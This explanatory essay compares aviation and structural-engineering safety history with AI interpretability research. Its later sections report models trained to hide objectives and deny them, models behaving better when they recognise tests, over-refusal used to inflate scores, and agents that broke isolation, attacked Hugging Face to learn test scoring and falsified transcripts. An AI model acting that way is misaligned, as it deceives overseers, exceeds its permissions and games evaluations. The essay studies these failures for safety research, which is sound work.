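Suppose the model predicts one failure per billion hours, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it has missed something that would cause a failure every 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then about 11 per billion hours. Nearly all of that comes from the possible mistake, so refining the prediction would barely change the answer. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend estimating the chance that each assumption holds and, to be cautious, treating the system as failing whenever one does not.

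Downer attributes the reliability of airliners to long experience. Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, and Downer calculates in *Book Review* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Engineers calculated and tested what they could, and the industry then spent decades investigating crashes and close calls and correcting what the models had missed. Manufacturers also delayed or gave up tempting innovations to keep their designs stable, so that lessons from one aircraft applied to the next.

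In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) proposed the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold. He contrasted it with sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several trivial faults happen to combine. Engineers learn little from a normal accident, which is unlikely to happen twice in the same way. Epistemic accidents are most likely in new kinds of design and will probably recur until somebody corrects the belief. Downer later called them "rational accidents" and, in *Rational Accidents*, applied the idea to nuclear reactors and deep-sea drilling platforms.

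### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is a flight between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in its accident report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*. At 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of cabin skin and structure tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, and eight of the other 94 people aboard suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui.

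Boeing had two reasons to think this could not happen. The first was the design of the skin, which was divided by straps into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that the skin would flap open and let the pressure out harmlessly. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as predicted.

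The second reason was a fatigue test in which Boeing pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it intended the aircraft to make, and found no major cracks. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-297 N73711, Thursday 28 April 1988*, the Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. That was about 20 per cent more flights than Boeing had intended, but only 60 per cent of the number simulated in the test.

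Downer traces the failure to the joints where sheets of skin overlapped. On early 737s, the glue in these joints sometimes failed. Salt water seeped between the sheets, corroded them and pushed them apart, which strained the rivets and started tiny cracks around their holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed none could grow from invisible to 40 inches long between inspections. On Flight 243, many small cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. The test could not have revealed this, because the test fuselage was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory.

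The NTSB instead gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect significant damage in the joint, as the FAA's *Boeing 737-200* records. Airways' *Aloha Airlines Flight 243* adds that Aloha's short hops meant its aircraft accumulated flights twice as fast as Boeing had assumed in its maintenance advice. Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that the warning signs stood out only after the accident. A mechanic who saw a few small cracks had no reason to think they would join.

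Downer is probably right about the cracks joining, but less convincing about the rest. The industry had long known that some early 737s had faulty joints, yet the old fuselage Boeing later tested was also properly glued. A test of a single specimen was also weak evidence, as it had been for the Comet, because fatigue life can vary ninefold between identical structures. With even a fraction of that variation, one fuselage could survive 150,000 cycles and another fail at 90,000.

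Downer says that his argument does not depend on the Aloha accident. He reasons that if the best engineering knowledge always contains some errors, some accidents must result from reasonable mistakes. That is sound, but it shows only that such accidents exist. He accepts that they may be a small share of the total, and that many, perhaps most, of the avoidable accidents result from the way organisations work. For example, the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024 seems to have been missing some of its bolts, and preventing that required no new knowledge.

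### What it takes to learn from an accident

Downer's explanation of airline safety relies on learning from accidents, but an accident by itself only adds one to the number of failures. To prevent another, engineers have to work out which of the aircraft's thousands of features caused the first. The engineers who modified the Comet after its first crash of 1954 failed to do this. Downer himself thinks that if Flight 243 had vanished into the ocean, other 737s would have failed in the same way.

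In principle, airlines could become safer without explaining any crashes, by no longer buying models with bad records and buying more of those with good ones. That works when failures are common, as they were on early steamboats. But suppose a new airliner has a fault that causes a crash every 100 million hours on average, ten times the permitted rate. By the 3/λ rule, airlines would have to fly it for 300 million hours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 90 years. Investigators who can explain a crash can correct the whole fleet after one accident, and explaining a close call may let them do so before any accident happens.

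Keeping designs stable takes understanding as well, because someone has to judge whether a change is small enough for experience with the old design to still apply. Downer notes that regulators could never define a "light modification" exactly. Boeing misjudged such a change when it stiffened the tailplane of the Dan-Air 707.

These replies show that experience cannot replace explanation, but much of Downer's case still holds. The explanations that made airliners safe mostly came after failures that killed thousands of people, and they depended on facts from wreckage that had not been in any model. Aviation is therefore good evidence that engineers can use a failure to prevent the next one, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee failures in a technology with no service record, as an AI developer has to do in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use).

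Relying on service experience also holds back capability. Downer says manufacturers were slow to use composites in airliners, despite their obvious advantages, because switching would have meant abandoning decades of knowledge about how aluminium cracks and bends. A better theory of how composites fail would have let manufacturers build lighter aircraft sooner at the same risk.

### How safety knowledge becomes performance

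A simple calculation shows how large such gains can be. Suppose a part must carry a load that averages 100 units and varies with a standard deviation of 10. (The standard deviation measures typical spread. About two-thirds of loads will fall between 90 and 110.) The engineer is also unsure how strong the part is, with a standard deviation of σ. The part fails if the load exceeds the strength. If the two vary independently, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(10² + σ²). A design rule might require the average gap to be three times that, so the part needs an average strength of

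100 + 3√(10² + σ²)

If both quantities follow the usual bell curve, this leaves a failure chance of about 1 in 740.

| Uncertainty about strength (σ) | Average strength required | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 195 | |
| 20 | 167 | 28 |
| 10 | 142 | 25 |
| 0 | 130 | 12 |

An engineer who learns enough to reduce σ from 30 to 10 no longer needs 53 of the original 195 units of strength. The designer can use this gain in different ways:

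- Leave the part as it is. The average gap is then 6.7 standard deviations instead of 3, and the calculated chance of failure drops to about 1 in 100 billion.
- Make the part weaker. If weight is proportional to strength, the part can be 27 per cent lighter with the same failure chance as before.
- Keep the part and raise the average load from 100 to 152, assuming that the load still varies by 10. The builder can use the extra capacity for more cargo or a longer span.

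The savings get smaller as σ falls, because better knowledge of the strength doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the load. Once engineers understand a material well, they gain more by studying the loads.

The figure of 1 in 100 billion isn't literally reliable, because it assumes that the bell curve holds for events far too rare to observe. Downer distrusts this kind of assumption. The calculation also covers only the kind of failure the engineer has thought of. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, for example, had a large margin against steady wind but fell because of flutter.

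Better knowledge doesn't make a part stronger, either. If σ was 30 because nobody had measured the strength well, a careful study might show that the average is 150 rather than 195. The part would be no more dangerous than before, but its owner would now have grounds to repair it. If the study confirmed 195, the owner would be more confident but no safer, unless the old doubts would otherwise have led to a harmful decision.

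How new engineering knowledge is used depends largely on the rules. If a building code fixes the required gap at three standard deviations, and builders compete on price, they will use everything engineers learn to save material, and the chance of failure will stay at 1 in 740. Nobody can save steel on a structure that already exists, so new knowledge about it is used for assurance, repairs or allowing heavier traffic. After 1940, bridge engineers used what they learned about flutter both to repair old bridges and to build longer new ones.

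Something similar happens with computers. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers sometimes replace hardware with software because the hardware is not reliable enough. They often then add functions that the old equipment could not perform, and the extra complexity offsets some of the gain in reliability.

The claim that understanding is mainly useful for reliability is harder to test than it appears, because designers can use the same finding about strength to make a product safer or to make it perform better. A historian who counts how often they did each is partly measuring what customers, competitors and regulators wanted at the time.

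### What remains of the asymmetry

Inventing a technology differs from assuring its safety partly because one event proves that something can happen, while no finite number of events proves that something will hardly ever happen. This logical difference does not always separate capability from safety, however. One crash proves that an aircraft is dangerous, just as one flight proves that it can fly. An inventor who claims that a machine will work nearly every time needs the same long record as someone who claims that it is safe.

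How much this matters in practice depends on the cost of failure. Suppose each failure does harm *C*, and people will accept an average harm of *A* per use. The failure chance must then be no more than *A*/*C*, and the number of successful trials needed to show it is about

3*C*/*A*

If a failure costs $100 and people will accept an average loss of $1 per use, 300 trials are enough. If a failure costs $1 billion, the same limit requires 3 billion trials. Trials also become harder to arrange, because a manufacturer can test thousands of light bulbs until they burn out but cannot test reactors to meltdown.

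When trials are quick, testing can be enough even for a strict requirement. Butler and Finelli give the example of a program that responds only once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test. Testers could expect to take about 16 months to check that it fails no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that responds once a month would take 16 days. These figures assume that testers can recognise a wrong answer just as quickly. Most programs that control machines respond many times a second, so testing is rarely enough to show that they meet such a strict requirement.

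The asymmetry also disappears when a device is useless unless it is dependable. A heart pacemaker that works only nine days out of ten is not worth having, so its inventor has to demonstrate reliability to have a worthwhile invention. The asymmetry is also absent for inventions such as the nuclear reactor, where understanding had no special connection with safety because the builders needed theory to make the device work at all.

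That leaves technologies that people can build by trial and error but whose rare failures would be disastrous, such as high-pressure boilers and jet airliners. For these, engineers need more than tests. Suppose two separate safety systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 trials of each would be enough to check. Both would fail together only once in 100 million demands, provided that nothing can disable both at once. To rule out such a shared cause, engineers must understand how the systems could fail together, even if they cannot explain everything inside either one.

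## What interpretability has been used for in AI

A model can behave well in every test and still have learned an aim that its developers would reject. More tests of the same kind may not reveal it, because they can all miss it for the same reason. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment to see whether investigators could find such an aim and whether looking inside the model helped.

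### Finding a planted objective

Anthropic's researchers trained a model to aim for high marks from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, even where the researchers knew the grades were wrong. They then trained it not to admit this when asked. Four teams who had not been told the objective tried to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and a sample of its training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

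This result is weaker evidence for interpretability over behavioural testing than it appears, because the successful teams could search the training data as well as examine the network, and between them they did both. A team with the data but no access to the internals might have done just as well. The experiment included no such team and only one model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or arguing against AI regulation, using either example conversations or invented documents about the model's own behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. There was one model for each combination, 56 in all. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and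 ended each run with up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
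| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not need access to the models' internals. Interpretability tools did help with the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6 per cent. Interpretability tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

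The model in Anthropic's 2025 experiment had also been trained on invented documents, and interpretability tools later worked best on models of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple techniques recovered some of the text such models had been trained on. A harmful aim that a model learned gradually, from a lot of varied training, might be much harder to detect.

Interpretability tools sometimes helped much more than the averages suggest. Using ordinary chat, the investigator never discovered that certain models opposed AI regulation, but it succeeded 88 per cent of the time on one group of them when it used an "activation oracle", a second model trained to describe the first one's internal activity in words. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a case in which another tool listed the concepts most active inside the model while it answered 50 general questions.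 Several of these concepts concerned AI governance and regulation, so the investigator knew what to ask about.

The investigator also used its tools poorly. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the investigator often called them only five or ten times before going back to chat, or could not tell useful output from noise. A better investigator might learn more from the model's internals. Because each run added only one tool to ordinary chat, nobody knows how much internal access would add to the best behavioural method, which a developer with both would want to know.

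### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The tool that listed active concepts was a sparse autoencoder, the technique interpretability researchers had placed most of their hopes in. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity inside a model as a short list of active "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept a person can name.

A team at Google DeepMind had spent years on the method, and in 2025 it checked whether sparse autoencoders were any use for a practical job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the detection of harmful requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safety training). They compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe gives each point in the text a score

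*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

where the *x*s are the numbers describing the model's activity at that point. The researchers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by fitting them to examples labelled harmful or harmless, and they flag a request if its highest score passes a threshold.

They fitted the detectors to 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised by jailbreaks absent from the first set. They expected the sparse autoencoder to do well on the unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on incidental wording. Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the first set, and one using about 20 fit it but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about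 half the gap.

The team also fitted a probe to the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. This probe did worse on the new requests too, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, though it expected sparse autoencoders to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They had already helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Those differences could have made the simple probe look better than it was if they had not been corrected.

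Other researchers had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding sparse autoencoders to simple methods brought no consistent gain, and that simple methods could find the same kind of flaw in a dataset. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features.

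Probes have done better. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported in January 2026 that they were using probes to detect misuse. The main advantage of probes is that they need little computation. In the 9-billion-parameter model that Smith and colleagues studied, a probe needs a few thousand multiplications for each word it scores, while a second model of that size would need billions to read the same word.

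A developer can therefore check all traffic with a probe and run the expensive checker only on what the probe flags. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the probe catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, it will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking all of these would annoy many users, but sending them to the expensive checker costs about a hundredth as much as having it read everything.

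A probe captures a regularity without explaining it. It shows that certain activity accompanies harmful requests, but not how the model recognises them or what it will do next. Like other measured regularities, it can fail in conditions unlike those it was fitted to. Google DeepMind found that probes fitted to short texts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them. A filter that reads only the text can do the same job as a probe, so the benefit of using the model's internals here is mainly a monitor that needs less computation.

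### Models that recognise a test

Evidence from inside a model is more useful when the model can tell that it is being tested, because a model, unlike a bridge, might behave better during an inspection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on that belief.

Anthropic investigated whether a model behaved better in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. It described the work in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The researchers looked for internal activity that went with recognising a test, suppressed it, and ran some of the safety tests again. The model misbehaved more often in some of them, which suggests that recognising the tests had been improving its results.

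Suppressing a pattern can disturb other things in the network, so the increase does not precisely measure how the model would behave outside a test. Still, a purely behavioural test could not have made the same comparison. Testers can make a scenario more realistic, but they cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether the model detected the test. They can also count how often the model mentions being tested, but this misses cases where it detects the test without mentioning it. Anthropic has since used internal evidence in other system cards, usually to follow up on something already seen in a model's behaviour.

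### From induction heads to H3

The best-documented use of interpretability to design a more capable model began with a discovery about copying. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic's researchers took apart small language models and found a mechanism they named the induction head. Most language models contain attention heads, parts that let the model look back at earlier words. Suppose that a text has mentioned Leon Moisseiff once and has just reached the name "Leon" again. Two heads then work together:

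1. One head has attached to each word a record of the word before it, so "Moisseiff" carries the record "Leon".
2. The other head searches for an earlier word with the record "Leon" and finds "Moisseiff".
3. It copies that word forward, which makes "Moisseiff" the likely next word.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that induction heads form early in training, around the time models suddenly get better at using what came earlier in a text.

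Attention takes a lot of computation because each word has to be compared with every word before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles their computation. In 2022, however, they were worse at language than models with attention.

Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used two small exercises to find out why. In one, a model had to do what an induction head does, which is to remember which symbol followed a special marker and produce it when the marker appeared again. In the other, it had to recall the partner of a given symbol from a list of pairs. On the induction exercise, models with attention scored 100 per cent and two earlier state-space designs scored 36 per cent or less. Fu and colleagues concluded that those designs lacked a way to remember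 a particular symbol and compare it with later ones. They added a part that stores recent symbols and a multiplication that makes the comparison. The resulting design, H3, also scored 100 per cent on the induction exercise.

H3 then came close to standard models on ordinary text, and a version that kept two attention layers slightly outperformed them. Dao and Albert Gu built on H3 in 2023 with a design called Mamba, which they also tested on an induction exercise. Nvidia and other companies have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

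Interpretability research deserves part of the credit for H3. It identified a small skill that mattered for language, which gave designers a quick test. But the exercise with pairs came from older research on memory in neural networks, and the designers still developed the model by building versions and measuring them. They could have noticed that state-space models copied badly without examining any model's internals, but interpretability made it easier to guess that this weakness was worth fixing.

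More recent claims are about using interpretability to train models. In early 2026, Goodfire reported that it had read signs of made-up facts from a model's internals and used them as a training reward, and that the resulting model was 58 per cent less likely to make things up. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The method also carries a safety risk, because a model trained against an internal detector may learn to avoid triggering it without stopping the behaviour.

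According to the published evidence, interpretability has contributed very little to progress in the most capable models. That progress has come mainly from more computing power, more and better data, and training on tasks with checkable answers. H3 and Mamba improved efficiency, so developers can do more with the same computers, but researchers had built powerful models with attention before anyone described an induction head. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so interpretability may have helped in ways that outsiders cannot see.

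### Ten failures mitigated by search

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI systems had reduced ten common faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks. If the systems did this purely by trial and error, that would weaken the case that developers need to understand a model to make it safe.

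The automated researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, working five at a time on one fault. Each read earlier work, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on one of the benchmarks. The researchers shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

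Scores rose on all ten faults. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task). The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

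Much of this looks like search guided by measurement. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea made no detectable difference. Their final recipes were elaborate, and they had mostly not tested the separate parts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

But the search built partly on earlier interpretability research. About a quarter of the 1,601 methods involved activation steering. To steer a model, researchers compare its internal activity in two kinds of case, such as honest and dishonest answers, and then add the difference to that activity, or subtract it, while the model runs. Methods against jailbreaks often adjusted the "refusal direction", a pattern that interpretability researchers had identified in 2024 as controlling whether a model refuses a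 request.

Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy with some techniques forbidden, which gives a rough idea of what steering contributed:

| What the automated researchers could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples), public data only | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with data they could also generate | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to stay close to a frozen copy's answers | 18.7% |
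| Any permitted technique, including steering | 26.4% |

The winning method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate that copy. If steering accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows, it contributed 7.7 of the 26.4 points, or 29 per cent. It may have contributed less, because the condition in the last row also allowed several other techniques. The difference could also be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single run. In a related experiment on sycophancy, repeated runs varied by more than the gaps between conditions, which were as large as 12 points.

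The winning method against deception used an idea about how the model works. It altered only the attention layers, to preserve the model's factual knowledge, much of which earlier research had placed in other layers. The automated researcher's method closed 82 per cent of the gap, but that score measures the method as a whole and does not show whether the choice of layers mattered.

The best human idea against deception rested on the same diagnosis, that the model has the right answer and changes it under pressure. The person who proposed it cited an experiment in which researchers copied a model's internal activity on a plainly worded question into the same model while it answered one that put it under pressure. The model then resisted the pressure in 86 per cent of cases, up from 49 per cent, which is good evidence that it had the right answer. The automated researcher reached much the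 same plan from the model's answers and published training methods, so the internal evidence supported the diagnosis but wasn't necessary for it.

For the most part, the fixes depended more on measurement than on understanding the particular model. Interpretability contributed techniques that the automated researchers could apply as rules of thumb, much as a boilermaker could fit a safety valve without a theory of explosions.

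People's knowledge of how such models go wrong mattered more in deciding what to measure. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version closed 48 per cent of the gap, against 22 per cent for the best version that passed every check, but it did so partly by refusing harmless requests. The team had expected that shortcut and set up a check for it in advance. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Another check looked for models that had learned to recognise tests, but it relied on what the models wrote, so it would miss recognition that did not appear in their text.

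The approach also needs a fault that somebody has already identified and can test for quickly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the automated researchers have nothing to work on when a fault is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. Five of these researchers working in parallel can finish 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours, but the same search would take 90 days if each method needed a three-day trial.

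### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions on a computer. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards, and it checked its account with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

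It also let in three independent investigators for six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources of evidence, a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out before acting. This evidence showed what the agents did and wrote rather than what was going on inside the models, so it was more like flight recorder data than the metallurgy of the Comet investigation.

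These records showed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The written reasoning also helped explain the agents' motives, which a list of actions might not have revealed. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for ways to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

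Transcripts have weaknesses as evidence that a broken piece of metal does not. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR itself says are often unreliable. A model's written reasoning also does not always reflect what led to its actions. Evidence from inside the model could in principle help to check that reasoning, for example by showing whether the activity that usually goes with deception was present while an agent wrote an innocent explanation.

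The investigation covered what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not why training produced models that would behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful results, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

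Some of the work of tracing a model's behaviour to its cause might not require interpretability. A developer that has kept copies of the model from different stages of training could run the same test on each and see when the behaviour appeared. That would identify the round of training responsible, but perhaps not what the model had learned from it. A model that learned to cheat only on impossible tasks needs a different remedy from one that learned to ignore limits whenever they get in its way, but the two could behave identically in the original test. Investigators could try to tell them apart with new scenarios, internal evidence, or both.

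### What a safety case would need

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it still has faults of this kind. Some researchers want developers to set out that judgement in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such cases, and that each case applies to a system only in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe as a writing assistant may not be safe when it can run programs on a company's network.

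A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Behavioural tests work best for the first claim, which gets harder to make as models improve. To support the second, a developer can have testers attack the safeguards, which can include probes. Internal evidence matters most for the third, because a capable model that would cause harm might recognise the tests and behave well in them. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of three possible arguments for the safety of future models. One relied on interpretability methods that did not exist yet, one on monitoring and restricting the model, and one on showing that its training gave it no incentive for sabotage.

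The AuditBench figures suggest how far current methods are from supporting such a claim. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden harmful behaviour. It runs an audit that finds 58 per cent of such behaviours, the best average rate in that study, and the audit finds nothing. The chance that the behaviour is there anyway is

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

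So the audit reduces the developer's estimate from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. An audit that found 99 per cent of cases would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. The calculation also favours the audit by assuming that it never raises a false alarm. The AuditBench investigator made up to ten guesses about each model, and someone would have to check every guess without knowing the answer.

An interpretability tool could strengthen the argument without being the best single method, provided that it misses different faults from the other methods. If a second audit found only half of all hidden behaviours, but independently of the first, the two together would miss 21 per cent instead of the 42 per cent that the first misses alone, and a clean result from both would lower the estimate to about 2.3 per cent. The models that opposed AI regulation show that internal and behavioural methods can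 catch different faults. But a developer would need to know how often both miss the same fault in a real model, and so far researchers have measured such miss rates mainly on faults that they planted themselves.

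## Whether the history justifies funding interpretability for safety

Researchers can lower those miss rates only if somebody pays for the work, and some of the people who want it funded compare AI with older branches of engineering. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, likens AI researchers who see no need for scientific theories to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. An argument that runs from engineering history to safety funding has four steps:

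1. In the past, understanding a technology mainly served to make it reliable.
2. Interpretability is understanding of that kind.
3. So interpretability will help safety more than capability.
4. So money set aside for safety should pay for it.

Potts doesn't claim all of this. He also expects deep theories to lead to new techniques and products, which casts doubt on the third step.

### Testing the four steps

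The first step overstates the record. Engineers used research on fatigue and flutter to prevent failures, and then used it to build lighter cabins and longer bridges. Researchers have traced inventions back to science, but nobody has done the same for improvements in reliability. The evidence better supports the claim that understanding often, rather than mainly, makes technologies reliable, and the third step doesn't follow from that weaker claim.

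The second step is partly true. Interpretability resembles examining a broken part, because it deals with one particular product. But engineers could reuse the crack-growth law on the next aircraft once they had measured new constants, whereas a description of what one model's parts do may be useless for its successor.

AI researchers can also change parts of a model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes, an advantage the Comet investigators lacked. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described how this works in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers can ask a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, ask it the same about Babe Ruth, and then copy the internal activity from one run into the other, one piece at a time. The pieces that change the answer hold the fact.

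Even such controlled experiments can mislead. Nanda cites a study in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another. Later work showed that if a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". Nanda thinks the edit drowned out the old fact instead of deleting it. The original explanation was plausible but did not predict how the model would behave in untested conditions.

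Even if the first two steps were sound, the third would need its own support, because the first concerns all the knowledge gained so far and the third concerns the next piece. Potts's own evidence counts against the third step. He lists several cases in which interpretability improved models, starting with a 2013 method for finding what an image network responds to, which its inventors used to build one of the best image classifiers of the day. He says he has no success story for safety yet. One reason may be that researchers notice a higher test score more easily than an accident that didn't happen.

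The fourth step leaves out other ways to spend the money. Interpretability could do more for safety than for capability and still be a poor use of safety funding if the same amount would prevent more harm elsewhere.

### What supporters expect

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more ambitious case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people's ignorance of how their AI systems work is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That is an exaggeration if it covers ignorance of why machines fail, since steamboat owners ran boilers for decades without knowing why they burst. It is fairer as a claim about design, because nobody designs a neural network part by part.

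Amodei argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to behave well. He compares relying on behavioural tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also find jailbreaks one at a time by trial and error, and he hopes that seeing a model's internals would let them block whole classes at once. In the long term, he wants developers to run a kind of brain scan on a model before release, use the results to choose a remedy, and scan again to see whether it worked.

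In 2025 Amodei bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would come three to nine years after the systems it was meant to check. Amodei concluded that the research should go faster, and Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. At the time, its researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion, so they had found perhaps 3 per cent of the total.

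Potts is more cautious about safety, although he calls interpretability one of his favourite fields. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he says, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, to strengthen those tests and to have something to use when they stop working.

He supports this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internals.

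Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. He told Wiblin that he had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The research can be worth as much or more on this modest view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he once gave interpretability a 2 per cent chance of removing half of some risk, and now gives it an 80 per cent chance of removing 3 per cent of it. The expected reduction would have risen from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

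The modest view does rule out relying on interpretability alone. Nanda, one of the field's founders, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the difficulties of interpretability look no easier to overcome than those of behavioural testing, and he recommends it as one safeguard among several. He thinks it would deserve investment even if it helped only with systems that come before superintelligence. He also told Wiblin that the field is probably too popular compared with other safety research.

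### From an explanation to a safer model

The most detailed attack came from the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them. His main complaint was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

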